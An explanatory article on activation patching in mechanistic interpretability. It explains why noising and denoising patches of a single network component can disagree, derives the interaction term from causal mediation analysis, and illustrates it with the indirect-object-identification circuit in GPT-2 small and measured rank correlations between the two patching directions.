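# Interacting Mediators in Neural Networks and the Limits of Patching One Component at a Time

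## What does patching one component measure?

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the output of one internal component with the output it produced on a different input, and measures how much the network's answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list two dozen papers that use some version of the technique, under names such as causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

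Their opening example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". A researcher can rerun that prompt after replacing one part's activations (the numbers the part outputs) with those from a run on "The Louvre is in". If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the part carries information about which landmark the sentence names. If the activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead, the same procedure locates parts that represent the language. So a patch measures a part's role in the difference between two particular inputs. A part that responds identically to both inputs will score zero, even if the model depends on it heavily.

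Researchers commonly read the score as the component's own contribution to the answer, which assumes that the component's effect stays the same whatever the rest of the network is doing. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, that assumption usually fails. To see why, it helps to describe what a patch computes in terms borrowed from medical statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) retells Judea Pearl's example of a drug that acts on a disease directly but also gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome. Causal mediation analysis splits the drug's total effect into the share that runs through the aspirin and the share that does not. In a network, the prompt corresponds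 to the drug, the answer to the patient's health, and the patched component to the aspirin.

### The transformer as a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects, with no loops. In medicine such a graph is a hypothesis, but a neural network's program specifies it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the network's computation graph is by definition the full causal graph from input to output.

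A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position, and every layer changes it by addition. The layer's attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text and add what they compute. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, reads the updated vector and adds its own output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write this as two sums, with x for the stream entering the layer and h₁ to hₙ for its heads:

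z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x(next layer) = z + MLP(z)

Each function here includes the normalisation step that rescales its input. After the last layer, one more normalisation and a matrix multiplication turn the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these into probabilities.

Because the first sum includes x itself and the second includes z itself, information can always travel around any component. A component's bypass is everything that travels around it. For a head, this is the incoming stream plus the outputs of the other heads in its layer, and for an MLP, it is the stream before the MLP adds its output. In models that run a layer's heads and MLP in parallel, such as the Pythia family, a head's bypass also includes the MLP's output.

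Patching a head in the middle of the network also makes every later head and MLP recompute its output from the altered stream, so the measured effect combines all of those routes. Path patching is a finer method that changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing a head that affects the answer directly from one that acts through another head, since ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

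### The logit difference as outcome

Mediation analysis needs a single number as the outcome. This is usually the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For a sentence that should end in "Mary" and might wrongly end in "John", it is logit(Mary) − logit(John). A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference, so the measure separates choosing the right name from merely expecting a name.

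The logit difference also suits a network whose components add their outputs to the residual stream. Apart from the final normalisation, it is a linear function of that stream, so a component that writes a fixed amount in the direction of "Mary" changes it by about the same amount whatever else is in the stream. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. If an analyst measured probabilities, components would seem to interact simply because softmax is nonlinear. The logit difference removes that source of interaction, leaving only interactions that arise inside the network.

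The logit difference can also mislead when the model gives the wrong name a much higher logit than the right one, because a patch that just damages the computation will then raise the difference towards zero and look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

### Four runs and four effects

The clean input, a, is the prompt that produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input, a′, is an altered version of that prompt. A component M has activation M(a) on the clean input and M(a′) on the corrupted input. Y(a) is the logit difference on the clean input, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the logit difference when the model runs on the clean input with M's activation set to M(a′).

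Statisticians call an expression like that a nested counterfactual, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses it to define direct and indirect effects. For patients, it describes the health of someone who took the drug but also took exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Nobody can observe that outcome, but the equivalent run of a network takes a fraction of a second. Vig and colleagues consider this the great advantage of applying the theory to neural networks, because the experimenter can run the same sentence under every condition.

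Four runs are enough for one component and one pair of prompts. The logit differences below are made up.

| Run | Input | Activation of M | Notation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(a) | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) | 0.0 |
| Noising patch | clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) | 2.5 |
| Denoising patch | corrupted | clean | Y(a′, M(a)) | 0.5 |

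Subtracting one run from another gives the four effects.

- **Total effect:** Y(a) − Y(a′) = 4.0 − 0.0 = 4.0. The change of prompt as a whole is worth this much.
- **Noising effect:** Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The model loses this much when M alone is corrupted in an otherwise clean run.
- **Denoising effect:** Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 0.5 − 0.0 = 0.5. The model gains this much when M alone is clean in an otherwise corrupted run.
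- **Pure direct effect:** Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 2.5 − 0.0 = 2.5. The clean input achieves this much through the bypass, with M stuck at its corrupted value.

Papers often divide a patching effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the patch accounts for all of it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) does this for denoising. On that scale, the imaginary component scores 0.125 by denoising and 0.375 by noising, and both are correct measurements on the same two prompts.

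The noising effect and the pure direct effect always add up to the total effect, here 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.0, because the term Y(a, M(a′)) cancels when they are summed. The denoising effect and the pure direct effect may not add up to the total. Here their sum is 1.0 less than the total, and this difference is the interaction between the component and its bypass.

In practice, researchers average each effect over many prompt pairs and repeat the procedure for every component. They reuse the same clean and corrupted runs for all components, so a sweep over a model with 144 heads takes 144 more runs per prompt pair in each direction. Most studies sweep in only one direction.

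### One name for two quantities

Researchers use the term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for both patching effects, so a reader who moves between statistics and interpretability will eventually confuse the two.

Pearl introduced natural effects in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) because the older method of holding variables constant could isolate a direct effect but not an indirect one. His natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at its baseline value and changes only the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) restates it as the expected outcome under the baseline treatment with the mediator set to its treated value, minus the expected outcome under the baseline treatment alone. With the corrupted prompt as baseline, this difference is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), the denoising effect.

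The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following earlier work by James Robins and Sander Greenland, calls the same quantity the pure indirect effect (PIE). He uses "natural indirect effect" only for the version with the treatment switched on, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which is the noising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt his usage because, they say, most patching studies patch in the noising direction. The term "natural indirect effect" already had both meanings before patching was applied to language models. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), a statistics paper, cites Pearl's work on mediation and defines the natural indirect effect in the noising form.

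The effect that Pearl's formula gives also depends on which prompt is the baseline. If the clean prompt is the baseline and the corrupted prompt is the treatment, the formula gives Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a). In the example, this is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5, which is the noising effect with its sign reversed. The survey by Mueller and colleagues defines an "indirect effect" as the metric on a normal run minus the metric after an intervention on the mediator, which is also the noising effect whenever the normal run uses the clean prompt. The label in a paper is therefore a poor guide to which effect was measured. That depends on which prompt the model was reading when the researcher swapped the activation, so "noising effect" and "denoising effect" are safer names.

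### How mediation analysis reached language models

Researchers had switched individual neurons on and off before 2020, but Vig and colleagues turned mediation analysis into a systematic way of scoring the parts of a language model. They studied gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 put about 22.4% probability on "she" and 3.1% on "he", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect in this example was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

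To find out which parts carried the effect, they kept the nurse sentence as input and set a neuron to the value it took on the man sentence. This is Pearl's form of the indirect effect, with the original sentence as baseline. For the direct effect, they fed in the man sentence and held the neuron at its value on the nurse sentence. The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used two existing collections of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Winobias and Winogender, and changed "she" to "he". They ran five sizes of GPT-2, from a distilled model with 82 million parameters to one with about 1.6 billion, and repeated some experiments on other transformers.

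The effects were concentrated in a few heads. On Winobias, intervening on 10 well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Vig and colleagues also reported that, for attention heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which means there was little interaction.

By 2026 the framework was being used to organise the whole field. Mueller and colleagues, in *Computational Linguistics*, treat mechanistic interpretability as the extraction of causal graphs that explain how a model's intermediate computations mediate its outputs, and they sort the literature by the mediator each study picks. Whole layers are few and easy to search, but hard to interpret. Neurons and attention heads are finer and can still be enumerated, though many have no clear meaning. Directions in activation space that do not line up with single neurons are often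 the easiest to interpret, but finding them requires training an extra tool, which may misrepresent the model. The definitions of the four effects apply to all of these mediators, because M can be any activation a researcher can overwrite.

### The IOI task and its corrupted prompts

Much of what researchers know about interacting components comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by present standards. The researchers tested it on over 100,000 sentences, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the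 correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

A patching study of IOI needs a corrupted partner for each sentence, and two kinds are in common use.

The swapped prompt keeps both names and changes which one repeats. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", so Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John". The result is still an ordinary IOI sentence. The model now favours "John" about as strongly as it favoured "Mary" before, so the logit difference changes sign and the total effect is roughly twice its clean value.

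The other kind replaces all the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call the distribution of such sentences pABC. The sentences are still grammatical, but no name repeats, so there is no single sensible answer. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears, so nothing in the sentence should make the model predict one over the other.

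These two prompts test different things about a component. In the swap, a name still occurs twice, and only which name it is and where it first appeared change. The pABC prompt has no repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda list several other variants, including one that turns "John and Mary … John" into "Mary and John … Mary", which changes the correct name but keeps it in second place. They suggest using narrow changes to find out what a single component tracks and broad ones to check a finished explanation.

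### What to put in the activation's place

Ablation is the general term for removing the information a component carries, and copying in an activation from a paired prompt is one way to do it.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant too. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

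Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over pABC sentences. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, the replacement would still have carried the information that some name repeats, which is half of the information the task requires. They also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

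Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on one other input. When that input is the corrupted partner of the clean prompt, this is the same as the noising patch in the four-run table.

Mueller and colleagues describe the choice between ablations that ignore the input and paired prompts as a trade-off between precision and coverage. The ablations catch any component with any influence, including those irrelevant to the task being studied. For example, in a test of whether a model picks "is" or "are", removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may hurt performance on sentences about dogs, even though the neuron has nothing to do with grammar in general. Paired prompts isolate one contrast but miss everything the contrast leaves unchanged.

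Mean ablation has a more basic limitation for studying interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that no input produces an averaged activation, so there is no corrupted prompt on which to run the model. A researcher can still measure how much the output drops after ablating a component, but cannot do a corrupted run or a denoising patch, and so cannot compare the two patching directions. Zero ablation has the same limitation.

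### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues test a proposed circuit by knocking out everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Their IOI circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, each at particular token positions. When they mean-ablated the other heads, the circuit retained 87% of the model's logit difference.

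The heads carry out a procedure that a person could follow: identify the names, discard the one that repeats, and output the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" (attention is a head's weighting of the positions it reads from) and record its position. Induction heads reach the same result less directly, using information about "John" that previous-token heads have already copied to the word after it. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads, with S for the repeated subject, read this signal from the second "John" and shift the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The signal from the S-inhibition heads is mostly about position, so the position of the first "John" influences the name movers more than the name itself does.

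Negative name movers behave like name movers but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers mostly take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out, and Wang and colleagues found them only by knocking out all the name movers at once.

In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. A question mark indicates a head that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list as a "fuzzy" member of its group.

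| Group | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the subject to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0, L0H10 (?) | Signal at the second mention that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9, L5H8 (?), L5H9 (?) | Supply the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
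| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Largely take over copying when the name movers fail |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues did not map the MLPs, which ran normally throughout. The measured effect of patching any of these heads therefore includes effects that pass through later MLPs.

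The choice of corrupted prompt affects the early groups of heads. In a swapped prompt, a duplicate-token head still detects a repeated name, but at a different position. A pABC prompt has no repeated name, so the induction and S-inhibition heads do not receive the duplicate-token signal they depend on. If a researcher restores a clean duplicate-token head in a pABC run, that signal returns, but the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy.

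## Why do the two directions of patching disagree?

Restoring a duplicate-token head's clean activation in a pABC run can barely improve the answer, but corrupting the same head in a clean run makes the answer clearly worse, because the later heads in that run depend on its signal. For one such head in GPT-2 small, L3H0, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an average denoising effect of 0.00 and an average noising effect of 0.54 on the logit difference, over 1,000 prompt pairs. The head's activation changes by the same amount in both experiments, but the rest of the network is in a different state.

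### Deriving the interaction

To turn this into a formula, Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the residual stream just after a component M has written to it. One part is M's output, h, and the other is everything else, r, which is the bypass. The later layers read the sum, r + h.

Even a head in the first layer has a bypass, since the token embeddings travel past it. If a researcher patches a head at only one token position, the bypass also includes the head's outputs at the other positions. To remove the bypass, the researcher would have to overwrite the entire residual stream at every position. The later layers would then depend only on the patched values, so a noising patch would reproduce the corrupted run exactly, a denoising patch would reproduce the clean run, and both effects would equal the total effect.

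Now write r and h for the values on the clean prompt, r′ and h′ for those on the corrupted prompt, and Φ for the logit difference that the later layers compute from them. The two patching effects are

NIE = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

PIE = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′)

Both lines replace h with h′. The first does it beside a clean bypass and the second beside a corrupted one. The interaction is the first line minus the second:

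INT = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r, h′) + Φ(r′, h′)

In the notation of the four runs, this is

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

For the imaginary component in the four-run table, this gives 4.0 − 0.5 − 2.5 + 0.0 = 1.0. Two identities follow:

NIE = PIE + INT, here 1.5 = 0.5 + 1.0

TE = PIE + PDE + INT, here 4.0 = 0.5 + 2.5 + 1.0

TE is the total effect, and PDE is the pure direct effect. Both identities hold exactly for any prompt pair and any network because the extra terms cancel. In this example, two thirds of the noising effect comes from interaction.

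The interaction would always be zero if the later layers responded linearly to r + h, but they contain several nonlinear steps. For instance, an attention head multiplies a query vector by a key vector to determine where it attends. If M supplies part of the query and the bypass supplies part of the key, M's influence on the attention depends on what the bypass carries.

A positive INT means that M's effect is higher when the bypass is clean. A clean bypass therefore makes M help more if M helps the answer, or hurt less if M hurts it. An example of the second case is a denoising effect of −2.0 and a noising effect of −1.5.

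### Four small examples

Suppose only two components in a network matter, M and N. Each outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the later layers combine these values by a simple rule. The researcher patches M, so N is the bypass.

| Rule | Clean run (M=1, N=1) | Corrupted run (M=0, N=0) | Noising patch (M=0, N=1) | Denoising patch (M=1, N=0) | NIE | PIE | INT | Total effect |
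|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The rules treat M and N alike, so patching N gives the same scores.

Under the AND rule, a researcher who only noises would credit M and N each with the whole output, so the two scores would add up to twice the total effect. A researcher who only denoises would give both components zero and look for the source of the behaviour elsewhere. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical version of this case from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins, and the drug and the proteins then attack the disease together. Neither works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug cures people.

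The OR rule reverses the mistakes. Noising M alone changes nothing because N keeps the output at 1, and the same holds for N, so a researcher who relied on noising would leave both components out of the circuit. Denoising either one restores the output to 1, so each gets full credit.

If the effects of M and N simply add, the two directions agree and the scores of M and N sum to the total effect. Researchers who read a patching score as the component's own contribution assume that effects add in this way.

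Exclusive-or gives an output of 1 when exactly one component is on. Noising M and denoising M both raise the output from 0 to 1, so M looks harmful in the first test and helpful in the second. Each reading is right for its own test, because M raises the output when N is off and lowers it when N is on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a similar reversal from epidemiology, a study that linked alcohol to more infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to less in older people. A researcher could easily miss an exclusive-or in a network, because the clean and corrupted prompts give the same output. Few people would choose such a pair to study, and scores could not be divided by the total effect, which is zero.

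All four rules fit the equation Y = bM + cN + dMN. AND is MN, OR is M + N − MN, and exclusive-or is M + N − 2MN. Substituting zeros and ones for M and N gives a denoising effect of b, a pure direct effect of c, an interaction of d and a noising effect of b + d. In these examples, INT is the coefficient of the product term, which statisticians add to a regression to let one variable's effect depend on another.

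A single MLP neuron can create that term. The residual stream already contains M + N, and a neuron computes AND if it outputs M + N − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the neuron's output once from M + N gives OR, and subtracting it twice gives exclusive-or.

### The earlier account in terms of gates

Heimersheim and Nanda had already used AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising differ, though without an interaction term. They imagine components A, B and C inside a larger network, where only C feeds the output. If C computes A AND B, noising any of the three changes the output, but only denoising C restores it. If C computes A OR B, denoising any of the three restores the output, but only noising C changes it. They conclude that denoising tests whether clean activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether they are necessary to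 maintain it.

C has no interaction in either circuit. The whole effect passes through C, so patching it accounts for the total effect in both directions. Although C performs the nonlinear step, the disagreement appears in the scores of A and B.

Their second example is a toy transformer that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Denoising the head brings back "Nobel" while "Peace" is still missing. The interaction therefore equals the total effect for the head and zero for the neuron.

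A clean activation from a late component already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that denoising such a component can therefore restore the behaviour even if the researcher has missed an important earlier one. In their terms, denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit. They make the same point with individual connections. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to repair the toy circuit. A researcher who instead corrupts everything outside the circuit has to leave both of those connections clean, as well as the one from the head to the neuron.

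Heimersheim and Nanda associate AND with serial dependence, in which a later head relies on an earlier one, and OR with parallel parts such as backup heads. But serial dependence alone does not produce a gap between the two directions. If the later head read only the earlier head's output, restoring the earlier head would also restore the later one, and both directions would give the total effect. The Nobel circuit has a gap because the neuron also needs "Peace", which reaches it by another route.

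The gates also treat every effect as all or nothing, which Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge is a simplification. INT measures the size of the gap, and it covers exclusive-or and all the cases in between. But its sign alone does not show how the parts are arranged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found heads in the IOI circuit that relate to the other heads in quite different ways, yet whose interactions have the same sign.

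### Three parts or four

Statisticians encountered this problem when they moved beyond linear models. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (Fu, 2024) describes the older practice of estimating mediation with two linear equations, one for the mediator and one for the outcome. These equations have no product term, so they leave out any interaction between treatment and mediator. The indirect effect is therefore the same size whether the analyst holds the treatment on or off.

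Without that assumption, there are two ways to divide the total effect in two:

TE = NIE + PDE, here 4.0 = 1.5 + 2.5

TE = PIE + TDE, here 4.0 = 0.5 + 3.5

TDE is the total direct effect, Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)). The first division counts the interaction of 1.0 as part of the component's effect, and the second counts it as part of the bypass's effect. In 2013 VanderWeele proposed a three-way decomposition that lists the interaction separately, as "mediated interaction". Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this decomposition to transformers.

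A year later VanderWeele divided the pure direct effect as well, which made four parts. Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators*, write out all four as differences between counterfactual outcomes. The two new ones depend on a fixed value of the mediator, m*, which the analyst chooses:

CDE(m*) = Y(a, m*) − Y(a′, m*)

INTref(m*) = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) − CDE(m*)

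The first is the controlled direct effect. For the drug that gives patients headaches, with m* set to no aspirin, it is what the drug would do if nobody took aspirin. The second is the reference interaction, the change in the drug's direct effect when patients take the aspirin they would have taken anyway. It is interaction without mediation, because the drug did not cause them to take that aspirin. The four parts add up to the total effect:

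TE = CDE + INTref + INT + PIE

The four standard runs of a patching experiment separate PIE, INT and PDE, but they don't split PDE into CDE and INTref. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference interaction (INTref) is zero when m* equals the mediator's untreated value. In a patching study, that value is M(a′), so with this choice of m* the controlled direct effect (CDE) would equal the pure direct effect (PDE).

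A researcher could separate the last two parts with two more runs, one on each prompt, with M fixed at some other value. That value is hard to choose because a zero activation has no special meaning in a network, the way "no aspirin" does to a doctor. If zeroing the imaginary component gives logit differences of 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.2 on the corrupted one, CDE is 1.8 and INTref is 0.7. If setting the component to its average activation gives 3.1 and 0.3 instead, CDE is 2.8 and INTref is −0.3. The arbitrary choice of value has changed the sign of the reference interaction. PIE, PDE and INT are the same in both cases, so the three-way version suits networks better.

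### Who gets the credit?

One reason to attribute the interaction to the component is that INT is zero unless changing the prompt changes M's activation, so INT seems to be part of the prompt's effect through M. The division that Gao and colleagues call classical includes INT in that effect, as does every study that reports a noising effect as the component's contribution.

The same argument works equally well for the bypass, because INT is also zero if the bypass is identical on both prompts. Regrouping the four terms makes the symmetry plain:

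INT = [Φ(r, h) − Φ(r′, h)] − [Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h′)]

Read this way, INT is the amount by which the bypass's effect grows when M is clean. The formula supports both readings equally. In the AND example, M and N produce the output together, and no fact about M justifies giving it more credit than N.

Even the sign of the interaction depends on which prompt the researcher treats as clean. With swapped IOI prompts, either sentence can serve as the clean one. Exchanging their roles changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John", so the logit difference changes sign. The old noising effect becomes the new denoising effect and vice versa, so INT also changes sign. What looked like an AND now looks like an OR, although the model and the two sentences are the same.

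If a dataset uses each sentence of every pair as both the clean and the corrupted prompt, each component's average noising effect must equal its average denoising effect, however strongly the component interacts with its bypass on individual pairs. The sentences can't swap roles in this way with pABC prompts, because the corrupted sentence has no right answer.

The evidence therefore best supports the view that the interaction arises where later layers combine the two sides, and so belongs to neither side alone. Its value depends on the prompt pair and the outcome measure as well as on the component.

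### Should researchers remove the interaction or report it?

The argument for removing it is that many researchers want to describe each component's role without describing the rest of the network, and they can't do that with a score that depends on the state of the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree at least that anyone who wants a truly modular account has to explain and control for interactions.

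The simplest way to remove the interaction is to report only denoising effects, which do not contain it. In the AND example, however, this gives both M and N scores of zero and leaves the output unexplained. Another way is to treat M and N as a single component. Patching both together gives the total effect in either direction, but it does not show what each one does, and patching several components at once introduces further interactions among them. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the only methods guaranteed to control for every interaction require a full combinatorial or recursive search over the components, which is infeasible for models of current size.

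In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that mediated interaction should be reported because it can correspond to a recognisable biological process. They observe that medical researchers often regard it as a statistical nuisance.

The first example contrasts reversible with irreversible damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. This is mediated interaction. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the gonads and cause infertility long after the exposure has ended, which is pure mediation. Removing the original cause therefore helps only in the reflux case.

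Clownfish are an even clearer example, because the entire effect of males on the number of offspring is mediated interaction. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one adult male turns into a female. Males have no direct effect because they produce no offspring without a female, and no pure indirect effect because the female produces none without a male. An analyst who removed the interaction would have to report that males have no effect on the number of offspring.

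These hypothetical examples all have the structure of AND, which covers only part of what happens in networks. Ikram and VanderWeele also assume that the exposure never prevents the mediator or the outcome, and that the mediator never prevents the outcome. Negative name movers in transformers violate that assumption because they lower the score of the right answer. The paper therefore shows that a positive interaction can be a real mechanism, but it gives no comparable interpretation of a negative one, such as the −1 of the OR rule.

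Vaidyanathan and colleagues side with Ikram and VanderWeele. They suggest using interactions to measure how much a component's effect depends on the prompt and to test whether two mechanisms with no shared components overlap in function. Reporting interactions also has a practical advantage over removing them. If a study publishes both the noising and denoising effects, readers can subtract one from the other to get INT and use whichever score suits their question. With only one effect, they would have to run the model again to get the other.

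## When can the interaction be ignored?

The choice between noising and denoising makes little difference for some tasks, but for others the two directions rank a model's attention heads in almost unrelated orders. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a formula that accounts for much of this variation. The interaction depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the function that the later layers compute bends between the four runs.

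### The curvature formula

Let z be the residual stream just after component M has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the logit difference that the later layers compute from z. Let z′ be the stream in the corrupted run, and let u and v be the changes in M's output and in the bypass from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The four runs evaluate Ψ at z′, z′ + u, z′ + v and z′ + u + v.

| Run | Logit difference |
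|---|---|
| Corrupted | Ψ(z′) |
| Denoising patch | Ψ(z′ + u) |
| Noising patch | Ψ(z′ + v) |
| Clean | Ψ(z′ + u + v) |

These points are the corners of a parallelogram with sides u and v. Denoising M moves the stream along one of the sides parallel to u, and noising M moves it back along the opposite side. The two effects can differ only if Ψ slopes differently along those two sides. Second derivatives measure how a slope changes from place to place, and the Hessian is the matrix that holds all of them. Proposition 3.2 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues gives the difference as

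INT = uᵀ H̄ v

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. The formula is exact whenever Ψ is twice continuously differentiable. GPT-2 meets this condition, because its softmax, its normalisation and the nonlinearity in its MLPs are all smooth.

If Y = z² in one dimension, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so INT should be 2uv. With z′ = 1, u = 2 and v = 3, the four runs give 1, 9, 16 and 36. The denoising effect is 9 − 1 = 8 and the noising effect is 36 − 16 = 20. The interaction is their difference, 12, which equals 2uv.

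If both changes shrink to a tenth of their size, as they might if the two prompts were much more alike, the denoising effect falls to 0.44, the noising effect to 0.56 and the interaction to 0.12. The interaction drops from 60% of the noising effect to 21% because it contains the product of two small changes, while each patching effect shrinks roughly in proportion to one change. This is the main reason to expect denoising and noising to agree on similar prompts.

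The formula also gives an upper limit:

|INT| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two changes, and the last factor is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian on the parallelogram. The spectral norm of a matrix is the greatest length it can give a vector of length 1. The interaction must therefore be small when the changes are small and the curvature stays moderate, but it can also be small when the changes are large.

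Vaidyanathan and colleagues list two conditions under which the interaction is exactly zero, whether or not Ψ is smooth. The first is that the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, so that u or v is zero. The second is that the effect of moving M and the bypass together equals the sum of the effects of moving each alone. A function that is linear apart from a constant meets the second condition, but so do some curved functions. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and M changes only the first while the bypass changes only the second. If Y = z₁² + z₂², the function is curved in both directions, but the interaction is zero because neither coordinate alters the effect of changing the other. If Y = z₁z₂, the interaction is the product of the two changes.

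### Measured agreement between the two directions

To see how much the interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head twice, by mean noising effect and by mean denoising effect. They compared the two rankings using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small and the lowest values they found in larger models.

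| Task | Model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Swapped names | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | A profession becomes "man" or "woman" | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The start year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names (pABC) | 0.509 |
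| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names (pABC) | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The start year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives examples of the tasks other than IOI. In subject-verb agreement, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". In Greater-Than, it should continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

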